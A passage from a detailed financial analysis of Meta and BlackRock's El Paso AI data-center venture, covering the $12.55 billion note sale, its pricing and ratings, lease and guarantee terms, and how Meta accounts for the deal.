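If that budget is the $14 billion announced in July, the limit is $14.7 billion. The owners would presumably share the first $700 million of overruns in proportion to their stakes, with BlackRock's funds paying $560 million and Meta $140 million. Meta would pay everything beyond that. If the final cost were $16 billion, Meta would pay $1.44 billion of the $2 billion overrun.

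This duty reduces Meta's conflict of interest as construction manager, but only for spending above the limit, which would all be Meta's own money.

Lenders have less protection against a serious accident. If one delays the project by more than 18 months, Meta can end the lease without penalty, according to 赵, who attributes this provision to S&P's report. Meta would probably owe nothing under the residual value guarantee either, since "without penalty" would mean little if it still had to make up a loss of several billion dollars. The guarantee also covers the first 16 years of the lease term, and that term may not have started when the accident happens.

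Insurance would cover only part of such a loss. Zhitong Finance's *Meta (META.US) and BlackRock (BLK.US)'s $14 billion data center* puts the limit on property insurance at $427 million during construction and $450 million once the campus is operating. It also lists $218 million of cover for rent lost to construction delays. At 7.5%, interest on the notes is about $940 million a year, so the $218 million would cover less than three months of interest.

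Insurers normally set a limit by estimating the worst plausible loss from one event, so Zhitong Finance overstates the risk when it presents the property insurance as covering only 3.2% of a $14 billion project. The campus covers about 1,000 acres, and a fire in one building is unlikely to destroy the others. But a single building could cost well over the roughly $450 million insured, and a tornado or an explosion could damage several.

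The article is unclear about Meta's duty to cover uninsured losses. Meta may have to top up the insurance money until the total reaches $450 million, or it may have to pay up to $450 million on top of the insurance. Either way, a $2 billion loss would leave more than $1 billion uncovered, unless the duty to pay overruns also applies to rebuilding after an accident. The article warrants some caution in any case, because it places the campus on the main Texas power grid, which does not include El Paso.

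If Meta still wanted the capacity after an accident, it would have good reason to wait for repairs. The danger for lenders is that demand falls after an accident and Meta uses the delay to end a lease it no longer wants. Meta would also manage the repairs, so it would have some influence over whether they took 17 months or 19. A well-written contract would have an independent engineer make the final decision on the length of the delay, and would let Meta end the lease only for the damaged building. Meta and BlackRock have not disclosed whether their contract includes these terms.

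The evidence for these two terms is secondhand, because neither appears in the companies' announcement. Markets Media Europe quotes S&P as saying that Meta takes on substantial risk during construction, but the quotation includes no percentage for overruns. The accident exit is somewhat better supported because both press accounts attribute it to S&P, although Zhitong Finance may have relied on the same original reporting. Both terms are plausible, but the exact limits of 105% and 18 months come from these press reports.

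### How much flexibility Meta gets

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), an analyst asked about the company's obligations under such ventures. Susan Li said the partnerships let Meta reassess its computing needs every four years and that the value of the "backstop", or guarantee, declines over time. El Paso is part of the capacity for 2028 and later, when Meta's needs are harder to predict.

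The four-year lease cycle roughly matches the useful life of AI chips, which Capacity's *Meta’s $12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* (2026) puts at three to five years. When a lease term ends, many of the servers will be close to replacement, and Meta will have to decide whether to spend tens of billions of dollars on new ones. Leaving then wastes much less equipment than leaving halfway through a generation of chips.

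However, Meta cannot leave the lease before about 2032, six years after signing. If the rent only just covers the assumed payments on the notes, Meta will owe about $6.2 billion over the first term, plus the venture's running costs, and will get about $1.2 billion of it back as part owner.

The cost of leaving after that depends on how much a buyer would pay for the campus. In 2036, extending the lease until 2048 would commit Meta to rent worth about $9.5 billion in 2036 money, after subtracting its own share. In Example B, leaving costs $5.5 billion, so Meta saves $4 billion, the same amount the buyer pays for the campus. If the campus were worthless, leaving would cost $9.5 billion and save nothing. Meta's right to leave is therefore valuable if its own needs shrink while other companies still want data centers, but nearly worthless if the whole industry has built too much.

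Suppose Meta had instead borrowed the money itself and owned the entire campus. If it sold the campus in 2036 for $4 billion with $9.5 billion of debt outstanding, it would be $5.5 billion short, the same as in Example B. If the campus sold for $15 billion, Meta would keep all of the $5.5 billion left after repaying the debt, rather than $3 billion under the venture. On these assumptions, the venture makes Meta give up much of its gain in a strong market without reducing its loss in a weak one. Meta would do better under the venture if the threshold fell faster than the debt.

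Much of the flexibility Li described also comes from buying the servers later, which Meta could do even if it owned the buildings. Leaving a finished campus half empty would waste far less money than filling it with roughly $40 billion of servers that nobody needed.

Credit analysts disagree about how much choice Meta has. According to the bond-market publication IFR, S&P concluded that the Louisiana deal leaves Meta enough choice that its obligations need not count as Meta's own debt, and valued the guarantee at zero in that analysis. Moody's has warned that short leases with such guarantees can understate what technology companies effectively owe, Capacity reports. The 2036 examples support Moody's view if the whole industry slumps and S&P's view if only Meta's plans change.

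### What an empty campus would be worth

The guarantee depends on the buildings' fair value, which US accounting rules define as the price a seller would receive in an orderly sale between market participants on a given date. This excludes forced-sale prices and any special value a building has to one particular user. The El Paso contracts may use their own definition, but the idea is probably similar.

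The campus is built around Meta's needs. Meta can use its own network, software and maintenance staff there, while a new occupant might have to change the layout or the cooling. Only a handful of companies could fill a gigawatt campus, and most of them build their own. Smaller tenants could share it, but the venture would then need to divide the power and security systems and find several customers at once. If Meta left, it would presumably also take its servers.

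Appraisers have three usual methods. They can look at the sale prices of similar properties, but few campuses of this size have been sold. They can estimate the cost of building a replacement and subtract for age and outdated design. Or they can estimate the rent a new tenant would pay and convert it into a present value. This last method is probably the most relevant here and also the most open to dispute.

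For example, suppose two appraisers agree that the empty campus could earn $1.2 billion a year for 20 years after expenses. One uses a discount rate of 8% and arrives at $11.8 billion. The other considers the rent riskier, uses 12% and arrives at $9 billion. With a threshold of $10 billion, Meta would pay nothing under the first appraisal and $1 billion under the second. Meta gains from a high valuation, and the bondholders and BlackRock's funds gain from a low one. The choice of appraiser and the procedure for disputes could therefore affect the payment as much as the formula does.

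Changes in technology could lower the buildings' value well before they wear out, because each new generation of chips may need a different kind of building. This is a more serious problem than the mismatch *Capacity* describes between bonds that run for 20 years or more and chips that last three to five. That mismatch only partly applies to El Paso, because the bonds do not pay for the chips.

Newer AI chips fit more computing into each rack, so the rack draws more power and gives off more heat. Air can no longer cool the densest racks, so operators pipe liquid to them. Future racks may need larger pipes, different voltages or stronger floors. Meta can prepare for the chips it expects in 2028, but the campus may have housed four or five generations of chips by 2048. Moody's analysts, quoted by Zhitong Finance, warned that advances in AI, chips and cooling could make data centers obsolete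 before they earn back their cost.

A buyer would deduct the cost of conversion. If a modern campus of the same size were worth $12 billion in 2036 and the El Paso campus needed $4 billion of new cooling and electrical work, the El Paso campus's fair value would be about $8 billion. With a guarantee threshold of $10 billion, Meta would then pay the $2 billion difference. More efficient chips could lower the value further by reducing the power companies need for the same work, although cheaper computing might equally lead them to use more of it.

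The site adds some support to the value, because land with a working gigawatt power supply takes years to assemble and a buyer might want it even if the buildings needed major changes. But El Paso Electric plans to recover the cost of the neighboring gas plant from Meta as its customer, so a new occupant would have to settle who takes over that expense. A buyer who had to pay for both the plant and the building changes would offer less.

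Until 2044, if obsolescence lowers the buildings' value, BlackRock's funds bear most of the loss down to the threshold, and Meta bears most of any loss below it. If Meta stays to the end, BlackRock's funds will be left with their share of a 20-year-old campus with no guarantee of its value and possibly no tenant.

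## The $12.55 billion bond sale

On July 27, 2026, Sopaipilla Investor sold $12.55 billion of notes to pay for BlackRock's share of the El Paso campus. Rating agencies rate the notes the same as Meta's own debt or one step below it. The notes still yield 7.534%, which is more typical of junk bonds (those rated below investment grade).

### From first talks to pricing

The bonds were priced five days after the first press report of the sale. By Friday, July 24, the banks were discussing price with investors. 赵, citing the Financial Times, reported that early discussions put the yield above 7%. Some investors wanted a spread about 0.4 percentage points wider than the Hyperion notes had paid in October 2025.

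JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley then offered $12.3 billion of notes in a single series, initially suggesting a yield about 2.875 percentage points above Treasury bonds. By the end of Friday they had $20 billion of orders. On Monday they set the final size at $12.55 billion and the yield at 7.534%, a spread of 2.875 points over Treasuries. These figures come from *BlackRock Dodges AI Bond-Trading Flop After Offering Junk Yields*, a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives.

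The spread on Sopaipilla Investor's bonds therefore ended where it began, which is unusual for a popular bond. Banks normally open with a generous spread and cut it as orders arrive. When Meta sold euro bonds in November, it cut the spread by about 0.37 points on both the shortest and the longest issue, according to *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026).

Sopaipilla Investor sold about $273 million more in bonds than it first offered, according to Proximo's *BlackRock closes $12.5bn US data centre bond* (2026). The companies have not explained the increase. One possible reason is that Sopaipilla Investor has to pay the interest due during construction from the money it raises, so a higher interest rate means it has to borrow more.

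Press reports disagree about whether the spread was about 2.75 or 2.875 points. 李's *Meta为AI"烧钱"付出代价*, a Chinese report on the completed sale, gives the lower figure, measured over the 10-year Treasury bond. A different benchmark does not seem to explain the gap, because 金融界's *贝莱德发售123亿美元高评级债券 用于Meta得州数据中心* (2026) measures the 2.875-point price talk against the same bond. The higher figure is better supported because Bloomberg gave it both before and after pricing, and its later article gives the yield to three decimal places, while 李 rounds both the spread and the yield. Both accounts put the yield at about 7.5%, so the disagreement does not affect what Sopaipilla Investor pays.

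### What the notes cost

The notes mature in November 2048, but they are amortizing, so Sopaipilla Investor repays the principal in installments. Gambale and Barbuscia compared the notes to a project finance loan for that reason. The repayment schedule is not public. If there are 20 equal yearly payments after late 2028, as assumed earlier, the average dollar of principal would stay outstanding for about 15 years instead of the full 22.

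Interest on the full $12.55 billion is about $945 million a year, assuming the notes sold at face value. The table splits that sum using the 2.875-percentage-point spread.

| | Percentage points | Yearly cost, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Implied Treasury yield | 4.659 | 584.7 |
| Spread | 2.875 | 360.8 |
| Total | 7.534 | 945.5 |

The US government would have paid more than 60% of that interest on a loan of the same size. The comparison with junk bonds is a little unfair, because a 7.5% yield would have meant a much riskier borrower in a year when Treasury bonds yielded 2%. The spread over Treasuries is still very wide for the bonds' rating.

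At launch, the notes yielded about 0.4 percentage points more than the Hyperion notes were yielding in the market that day, according to Advisor Perspectives. On $12.55 billion, that difference costs about $50 million a year. The yearly cost falls as Sopaipilla Investor repays principal, but it would total roughly $750 million over the life of the notes on the assumed repayment schedule.

By one estimate, El Paso's interest rate is about half a point higher than that of last year's Hyperion deal. That estimate uses the price at which the Hyperion notes were trading in July 2026, so it understates the difference between what the two projects' owners pay. Hyperion's owners pay the notes' original rate of 6.581%, almost a full point below El Paso's. On El Paso's debt, that difference comes to about $120 million a year. Some of it may reflect higher Treasury yields, which would have raised the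 cost for any borrower.

At the final rate, interest until January 2029, plus a six-month reserve and fees, comes to about $2.9 billion. That accounts for the whole gap between what Sopaipilla Investor raised and its share of the construction costs.

Sopaipilla Investor owes the interest, but the money has to come from Meta's rent once the campus opens. If the lease ties rent to the final interest rate, Meta pays the extra $50 million a year that the higher rate costs. If the two sides fixed the rent before July 27, that money comes out of the return BlackRock's funds expected. Neither company has disclosed which applies. If Meta wanted lenders to accept a thin layer of equity, it probably had to agree to tie the rent to the final rate.

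### Weak orders and a strong first day

Investors placed $20 billion of orders for the notes, 1.6 times the amount on sale. The average bond sale in 2026 had drawn orders of nearly four times its size, which would have been about $50 billion for a sale this large.

This ratio is a crude measure of demand. Investors who expect a crowded sale ask for more bonds than they want, knowing the banks will give them only part of their order. The ratio also depends on the price offered. The table compares the El Paso sale with three others, using figures from Ehsan for the euro bonds and from 凤凰网's *Meta时隔六个月重返债市拟募资200亿美元，30年期利差2.5个百分点，AI开支持续加码* (2026) for Meta's dollar bonds of October 2025.

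| Sale | Size, billions | Orders, billions | Orders divided by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, October 2025 | $30 | $125 | 4.2 |
| El Paso notes, July 2026 | $12.55 | $20 | 1.6 |
| Alphabet, November 2026 | €6 | €17 | 2.8 |
| Meta, November 2026 | €9 | €53 | 5.9 |

Alphabet, Google's parent, has higher credit ratings than Meta, but its bond sale drew fewer orders relative to its size than Meta's did, very likely because it offered a lower yield. The El Paso bonds offered a high yield and still drew the fewest orders relative to their size, so investors really were reluctant to buy them.

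The notes rose in price within hours. On Monday, traders in the gray market, where investors deal in bonds before official trading begins, quoted them at a spread of about 2.6 percentage points. On the assumed repayment schedule, a 0.275-point fall in the yield raises the price by about 2.3 cents per dollar of face value, which gave the buyers a paper gain of close to $300 million.

That gain was in a sense BlackRock's loss, since a borrower whose bonds jump on the first day could probably have sold them at a lower yield. Those 0.275 percentage points cost Sopaipilla Investor about $35 million a year. But the order book was thin on Friday, so it could not have known that investors would accept a lower yield. In June, buyers of the first investment-grade bonds from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had taken significant paper losses when the price dropped after the sale. Some investors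 probably stayed out of the El Paso sale fearing the same, then bought once they saw the price hold.

If the Hyperion notes' spread didn't change, the El Paso notes' premium over them narrowed from 0.4 points to about 0.13 on the first day of trading, when the El Paso spread reached 2.6 points. About two-thirds of the original premium was therefore the price of persuading investors to buy $12.55 billion of notes at once during a bad week.

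The press has reported little on the notes' price since then. Large institutions trade them privately, and the best public guide is the price of the Hyperion notes, which depend on the same tenant and a similar guarantee. The Hyperion notes traded as high as 110 cents on the dollar soon after their issue, but had fallen to about 96 cents in the week before the El Paso sale. *Meta's AI bond just hit a record low as its stock soared* (Wise, 2026) reports that they were at a record low of 94.4 cents by September 22.

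If the yield on the El Paso notes rose by as much as Hyperion's over those two months, about 0.2 percentage points, most of the first-day gain would have disappeared, leaving the notes worth slightly more than face value. This estimate is loose because Wise did not separate the effect of Treasury yields from that of the spread, so the Hyperion notes may have lost value partly because all long bonds did.

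### The ratings and the missing pledge

S&P Global rated the notes A+, one notch below its AA- rating for Meta. Fitch and KBRA rated them AA-, which 赵 reports is the same as Meta's corporate rating. These were provisional ratings, which agencies base on draft contracts and issue before a sale.

Fitch described the notes as "senior secured notes", according to Markets Media Europe. "Senior" means that the noteholders come ahead of Sopaipilla Investor's other creditors, and "secured" means that they have collateral of some kind. This is compatible with S&P's deduction of a notch for the missing asset pledge, because the collateral is probably the 80% stake and the bank accounts that receive money from the venture, rather than the campus.

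A claim on the stake is weaker than a mortgage on the property. If the venture sold the campus for $10 billion while still owing contractors $500 million, a lender with a first mortgage would ordinarily be paid before the contractors. The noteholders would be paid only after them, from the 80% stake's share of the remaining $9.5 billion, which is $7.6 billion. Contracts can strengthen the noteholders' position by putting them ahead of Meta's 20% share or by barring the venture from taking on debts. S&P evidently did not think such terms fully made up for the missing mortgage.

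The difference between the agencies is small in practice. The noteholders won't need the collateral as long as Meta pays its rent and honors its guarantee of the buildings' value. The difference would matter most if Meta defaulted, which is very unlikely within several years for a company rated AA-. S&P analyst Viviane Gosselin called the structure very solid, even though S&P rated it below Meta.

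A cut to Meta's own rating is a more realistic threat. On October 30, S&P lowered its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, which signals a possible downgrade within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reports that S&P forecasts Meta's debt will rise from about 0.1 times its yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1.0 times in 2027, when it expects capital spending of over $225 billion. If S&P cut Meta to A+ and kept the notes one notch lower, they would fall to A. Few buyers would have to sell, because A is still four notches above the lowest investment-grade rating, but the notes' price would probably drop.

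*Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that S&P expects Meta's leased data centers to help lift the ratio to 1.3 by 2028, after a cash deficit of $71 billion in 2027. Each further venture like El Paso would then slightly weaken the rating on which the El Paso notes depend. The noteholders have no evident way to limit how many such deals Meta signs.

### Why highly rated notes paid so much

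Most of the spread must compensate noteholders for risks other than default, such as the chance that the notes lose value before they mature or prove hard to sell. If noteholders expected to lose 40% of their money in a default, a spread of 2.875 percentage points would compensate them for a default risk of about 7% a year, and nobody rates Meta anywhere near that risky.

Length is a large part of it. Meta's euro bonds of November 2026 allow a fairly clean test, because they have the same borrower, the same rating and the same sale date. Their spreads, measured over a standard euro interest rate, rise steeply with maturity:

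| Euro bonds due | Spread, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2031 | 1.03 |
| 2044 | 2.63 |
| 2065 | 3.33 |

Linear interpolation between the first two gives a spread of about 2.3 percentage points for a 15-year Meta bond. The El Paso debt also has an average life of about 15 years, so its length could account for more than a point of its spread compared with five-year debt. Investors are fairly confident that Meta will be able to pay in 2031 but much less sure about the 2040s.

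That leaves a gap of about 0.6 points between the El Paso notes and Meta's own debt of similar length. This gap would include the effects of the deal's complexity, the missing mortgage and the smaller number of eligible buyers. Investors in the El Paso notes have to judge a lease, a guarantee and a construction project as well as Meta itself. The estimate is rough because the two sales differ in currency and date. It is probably too low, since Meta's credit looked stronger in July than after S&P changed its outlook, and Meta's own bonds would have had narrower spreads in July.

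Investors charged more for El Paso than for Hyperion, although the two deals have nearly the same structure and El Paso's notes mature a little sooner. Capacity attributed the increase in July to the risk of the project itself and wrote that Meta's own credit had not deteriorated, but the prices of Meta's ordinary bonds contradict that. Markets Media Europe reported shortly after the sale that the average spread on those bonds had widened by 0.446 points over the past year, about as much as the increase investors wanted at El Paso. Meta had issued another $55 billion of debt in that time, which would have raised the average if much of it was long-dated, but investors were still charging Meta more on debt unrelated to El Paso.

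The supply of AI debt best explains the increase. Bank of America counted $270 billion of new debt from AI-related companies by early July 2026, nearly twice the total for all of 2025, according to 李. In June, the AI company Anthropic completed a $35 billion financing backed by leases on AI chips, 赵 notes. Many funds limit how much they hold in one company or industry, so a fund that already owns Meta's bonds, the Hyperion notes and Oracle debt may not want more of the same risk at any ordinary price, however safe it considers El Paso. The record orders for Meta's euro bonds fit this explanation, because Meta had never sold bonds in euros and many European funds would have been below their limits.

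The July selloff made the timing worse. In the week of the launch, Alphabet raised its forecast for capital spending, which revived worries about the returns on AI and about how much more the technology companies would borrow. Oil prices also jumped as the war in Iran escalated. A temporary scare would explain why the notes gained so quickly on Monday, but not why they were weak after the stock market had recovered. On September 22, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology stocks closed at an all-time high and Meta's shares rose by as much as 9%, while the Hyperion notes were at their record low.

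Doubts about AI demand are the hardest explanation to test because they also make investors warier of new supply. The comparison with Alphabet suggests that investors worry more about Meta's position than about AI in general. Both companies are spending heavily on AI and sold euro bonds two days apart, but Meta's spreads were 1.39 to 1.50 times Alphabet's at the closest maturities. S&P wrote that Meta's ability to earn money from its AI investments is "more limited than that of its peers", which could explain the gap. Alphabet rents computing power to other companies through a large cloud business, while Meta is only considering doing so.

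A collapse in AI demand could weaken Meta just as its guarantee came due, so holders of the El Paso notes cannot fully separate the risk of such a collapse from Meta's credit risk. An investor worried about either would have good reason to demand a higher yield for both.

### The AI debt market after July

Borrowing for AI continued to grow after the El Paso sale. By late October, companies had raised more than $450 billion worldwide for AI-related spending in 2026, according to Bloomberg data cited by 杨 in *全球投资级企业债利差创一年半新高，AI融资潮冲击信用市场*. John Lloyd, a credit manager at the investment firm Janus Henderson, expected the total for 2027 to approach $1 trillion. Credit analysts now separate AI-linked debt from other debt when they study new sales and performance, according to The Information's *AI Data Center Debt Is Showing Up Everywhere*.

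The average spread on investment-grade company bonds worldwide reached 1.29 points in October, the widest since May 2025. 杨 attributes the rise to higher oil prices and political turmoil in France as well as to AI borrowing. The US average was only 0.87 points, below its ten-year average of about 1.09 and less than a third of the 2.875 points the El Paso notes had paid. The pressure was concentrated in AI borrowers and had not become a general shortage of credit. SpaceX's bonds due in 2046, for example, traded at a spread of 2.79 points.

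Lloyd thought the market could absorb the new debt, though with some turbulence. Lakshmanan R of the research firm CreditSights instead saw the start of a more lasting rise in the price of credit risk. Travis King of Voya Investment Management said good results from technology companies might not reassure bondholders, because the companies could respond by expanding their spending plans.

Meta helped cause the October rise in spreads. It disclosed in its quarterly filing that it was considering raising hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, and that it wanted to do so before competitors used up the available funding. Investors who expect Meta to issue that much more debt have little reason to accept a low spread today.

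Borrowers with weaker credit had a harder time. In September, CleanSpark had to offer investors large concessions to finance another data center, even though Meta will be the tenant, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. The El Paso notes carried high borrowing costs but sold in full, probably because their ratings were within a notch of Meta's.

Meta's own bond sales in early November are the best test of whether the weak demand in July was temporary. Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds on November 3 and €9 billion of euro bonds the next day, about $25 billion in all. The euro bonds drew €53 billion of orders, the most any company had ever drawn in Europe. Investors were no longer as reluctant as they had been with the El Paso bonds, at least when Meta issued the bonds directly and in a new currency.

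The price had not come down in the same way. 凤凰网 reported that Meta opened the sale of its 30-year dollar bonds at a spread of about 2.5 points. The final spread may have been lower, since Meta cut the spread on its euro bonds by 0.37 points, and a similar cut would have brought the dollar spread to about 2.1 points. Meta owes this debt directly, so investors do not rely on a separate company or take on construction risk. El Paso's spread of 2.6 points in early trading no longer looks like an outlier by comparison, although the Meta bonds run for longer and would carry a wider spread for that reason.

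The evidence therefore suggests that roughly the last 0.275 points of El Paso's spread came from selling a very large issue in a bad week, and much of that disappeared on the first day. The rest of the spread remained in November. 李 reported in July that bankers were telling clients not to expect a large fall in borrowing costs soon, and Meta's November sale confirmed their view.

Sopaipilla Investor would benefit from a later fall in rates only if it could repay the notes early and borrow again more cheaply. Bonds of this kind often require the borrower to compensate investors for the interest they lose, which removes most of the saving. BlackRock has not published the redemption terms.

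## How the deal appears in Meta's accounts

Meta did not say in its July announcement how it would account for the El Paso venture. Stanciuc said the deal keeps most of the cost off Meta's balance sheet, which would match how Meta accounts for Hyperion. Meta records its 20% stake in Hyperion as an investment, does not count the campus among its own assets, and describes the rent and the guarantee in the notes to its accounts. It will probably do the same for El Paso, but the accounting depends on who controls the venture, how long Meta is likely to stay and what the finished campus is worth.

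### El Paso in Meta's filings

The El Paso data center probably first appears, unnamed, in Meta's accounts for March 2026. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, lists $1.48 billion of data center assets, mostly land and unfinished construction, that Meta decided that month to contribute to a third party for joint development. Meta reclassified them as "held for sale", a category for assets that a company expects to dispose of within a year.

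Meta's spending on held-for-sale assets closely matches the value of the El Paso site. Meta paid another $556 million for such assets in the second quarter, bringing the total to about $2.04 billion (Meta, 2026). At the same pace, it would have paid $185 million more in July, for a total of about $2.2 billion. The venture valued Meta's land and unfinished buildings at $2.3 billion. Meta may have included other sites in the category, and it probably had unpaid construction bills.

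If these assets belong to the El Paso data center, the venture took them over for roughly what Meta had spent, so Meta made little profit on the transfer. Meta was also already planning by March to bring in a partner, two months before the trade press reported a different plan.

The held-for-sale category also increases Meta's free cash flow, which investors watch closely. Meta leaves these payments out of capital spending, so the $556 million did not reduce its free cash flow, which was only $784 million that quarter. Subtracting it would have left $228 million.

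Meta probably won't record its later payments into the venture as capital spending either. In the first quarter, the recorded value of its Hyperion stake rose by $540 million, and Meta reported $544 million of purchases of equity investments, which its cash flow statement lists separately from capital spending. The El Paso rent will reduce free cash flow, but only once the leases begin.

The June balance sheet predates the deal by four weeks, so it cannot include Meta's stake in the venture. Meta filed the June report on July 30, two days after the El Paso announcement, according to Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet*. Coverage of the June and September reports has focused on company-wide totals. The table gives these totals in billions of dollars. The 2025 data come from opencapital.sh, the March 2026 data from Meta's report, the June data from btw.media, and the September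 data from InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026).

| End of | Leases signed but not begun | Other firm commitments |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 35.3 | – |
| June 2025 | 52.6 | – |
| September 2025 | 58.1 | – |
| March 2026 | 182.9 | 237.7 |
| June 2026 | 279.0 | 349.3 |
| September 2026 | 355.7 | 454.5 |

The leases grew tenfold in 18 months. About $68 billion of the increase in the third quarter of 2026 came from data center leases that Meta signed in July. The El Paso leases are probably not among them, because the July leases run for 18 to 20 years and the El Paso leases have an initial term of four years.

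El Paso accounts for very little of the September total. At Hyperion, Meta has committed to $12.31 billion of rent over four years for a campus costing $27 billion, which is 11.4% of the cost each year. At the same rate, rent at El Paso would be about $1.6 billion a year and $6.4 billion over the first term, less than 2% of the September total. An estimate based on the payments on the notes is similar, at $6.2 billion.

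### What Meta could lose

Meta reports its maximum exposure to loss at Hyperion as a single figure, $45.99 billion, which is the sum of four items. The table lists these items alongside estimates for El Paso, in billions of dollars. Hyperion's remaining funding is calculated as the total minus the other three items.

| | Hyperion, March 2026 | El Paso at closing, estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Value of Meta's stake | 2.4 | 1.3 |
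| Construction funding still to come | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Rent for the first term | 12.3 | 6.4 |
| Guarantee threshold | 28 | 13 |
| Maximum exposure | 46.0 | 22.2 |

Only the stake is on Meta's balance sheet. At Hyperion, that is about 5% of the maximum exposure.

The El Paso total is more than the campus will cost to build, because it counts both four years of rent on the buildings and a guarantee of their value. Meta would lose the full amount only if it left after the first term, the campus were then worthless, and the threshold had not fallen. The threshold will fall, and Meta would get part of its rent back as an owner, so the realistic worst case is somewhat lower, though still several times the amount that will appear on the balance sheet.

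### Whether Meta controls the venture

If Meta had to consolidate the venture, it would add all of the venture's assets and debts to its own. US companies once consolidated mainly businesses in which they held most of the votes. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, used that rule to keep large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. In response, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, introduced the variable interest entity in 2003, a category for businesses whose control depends on more than votes. Meta classifies the Hyperion venture as one. The El Paso venture probably qualifies too, because the guarantee protects its owners from losses that owners normally bear.

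Under the 2003 rules, a company generally had to consolidate such an entity if it bore most of the expected losses. Meta's guarantee might have met that test. FASB replaced that test in 2009, and a company now consolidates such an entity only if it is exposed to losses or gains that could be significant to the entity and has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's results.

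Meta clearly meets the condition on losses and gains, since it owns a fifth of the venture and could owe billions under the guarantee. It is harder to determine which activities matter most.

Meta's role as construction manager may be evidence that it controls the venture, because it influences the cost and opening date of a $14 billion project. But construction will end within a few years, and BlackRock's funds may have to approve the budget. Meta's role as property manager is weaker evidence of control, because routine maintenance affects the venture's results much less than having a tenant does.

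Meta has the most influence over the venture as its tenant, because every four years it decides whether to renew the lease that provides the venture's only income. But any sole tenant with a renewal option has the same influence, and using that option is exercising a right under its own lease, not running the landlord's business. The guarantee exposes Meta to losses but gives it no decisions to make.

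For the Hyperion venture, Meta concluded that the most important decisions are about remarketing the campus, which means negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta does not control those decisions, so it does not consolidate the venture. In its report, Meta describes this as a significant judgment that considered future property values and expected payments under the guarantee.

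The reasoning has a weak point, because remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, and Meta decides whether to leave. The guarantee also limits the effect of remarketing on the venture, since Meta's payment offsets a low sale price. Remarketing has its full effect only when the campus is worth more than the guarantee's threshold.

In that case the effect could be large. Selling an empty campus for $15 billion instead of $12 billion would bring the owners another $3 billion, and a new 15-year lease could be worth more than everything Meta pays in its first term. Meta's conclusion is defensible if Meta might realistically leave and other buyers or tenants would want the buildings. The same reasoning would apply at El Paso if BlackRock's funds control sales and new leases there, but the companies have not published those terms.

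If Meta consolidated only the venture, it would record the $14 billion campus as an asset and would ordinarily show BlackRock's $11.2 billion share as an outside interest within equity. The $12.55 billion of notes would appear on Meta's balance sheet only if it also had to consolidate Sopaipilla Investor, which issued them and which BlackRock controls. The companies have announced no borrowing by the venture itself.

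Meta must also consider whether it controls the buildings during construction. Under US lease rules, a future tenant that controls an unfinished building records it as its own property. Owning the land or the unfinished structure can establish control, as can a right to take the building over before it is complete. Managing the construction does not by itself establish control. Meta agreed to transfer its land and unfinished buildings to the venture at closing, which removes the most obvious reason to conclude that it controls them.

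### How much of the lease counts

Meta records no liability for the El Paso rent until the leases begin. According to btw.media, a company can sign a lease years before the building is ready, but the obligation goes on its balance sheet as a liability only when the lease starts. Meta's unstarted leases therefore differ from money it has already borrowed. At the end of June, they totaled almost ten times the $28.7 billion of operating lease liabilities on its balance sheet.

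When a lease starts, the tenant records a liability equal to the present value of its future payments, and an asset of similar size for the right to use the building. The payments include rent for the period the tenant cannot cancel, plus any extension it is "reasonably certain" to take. That is a high standard, and whether an extension meets it is the most important accounting judgment in the El Paso lease. The table shows the possible liability in billions of dollars, assuming level rent of $1.6 billion a year and a 6% discount rate.

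| Years counted | Total rent | Liability at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 31.9 | 18.3 |

Meta's disclosed rent commitment at Hyperion covers only the first four years. If Meta treats El Paso the same way, it will record about $5.5 billion for a campus it may use for two decades.

Accounting rules require a tenant to consider its economic reasons for staying. The servers, the fit with Meta's own network and the risk of a guarantee payment are all reasons to stay, although many of the servers will be due for replacement when the first term ends. Meta must weigh these reasons when each lease begins, so it may reach a different conclusion than it would today.

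Meta includes the guarantee in its lease liability only to the extent that a payment is "probable", which in US accounting means likely. Meta judges that payments at Hyperion are not probable, so it has recorded no liability for the guarantee there, which has a threshold of $28 billion.

Under this approach, a large liability can appear on the balance sheet suddenly. Suppose Meta comes to expect that it will leave El Paso in 2036, and the campus turns out to be worth $6 billion less than the threshold. The recorded liability for the guarantee might be zero while Meta is undecided, then jump to around $6 billion once it expects to leave. Readers of the accounts would probably learn about the loss at the same time as they learned about the fall in demand that caused it.

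### Operating lease or finance lease

US accounting rules divide leases into two types. A finance lease resembles buying the building with borrowed money, while an operating lease resembles ordinary renting. Before 2019, public companies kept operating leases off the balance sheet. Now both types appear on it, and a lease creates the same initial liability whichever type it is.

Operating and finance leases affect the tenant's accounts differently once the lease begins. With an operating lease, the tenant normally reports the same cost each year, and the rent reduces its operating cash flow. With a finance lease, it reports interest and depreciation separately, which makes the total reported cost higher in the early years. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases in its capital spending. Investors usually regard finance leases as closer to debt.

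A lease is a finance lease if it meets any one of five tests. The percentages commonly used in these tests are guidelines that the accounting standard permits but does not require.

| Test | Likely result at El Paso |
|---|---|
| The tenant becomes the owner at the end | Not met on the announced terms |
| The tenant is reasonably certain to use an option to buy | Not met on the announced terms |
| The lease covers most of the building's remaining life, often 75% | Not met if Meta counts four years |
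| Rent plus the guaranteed value equals nearly all of the building's fair value, often 90% | Uncertain |
| The building is so specialized that the owner could not use it for anything else | Probably not met |

Meta's reasoning on consolidation at Hyperion assumes that the owners could sell the buildings or find new tenants, so it would be hard for Meta to also argue, under the last test, that nobody else could use them.

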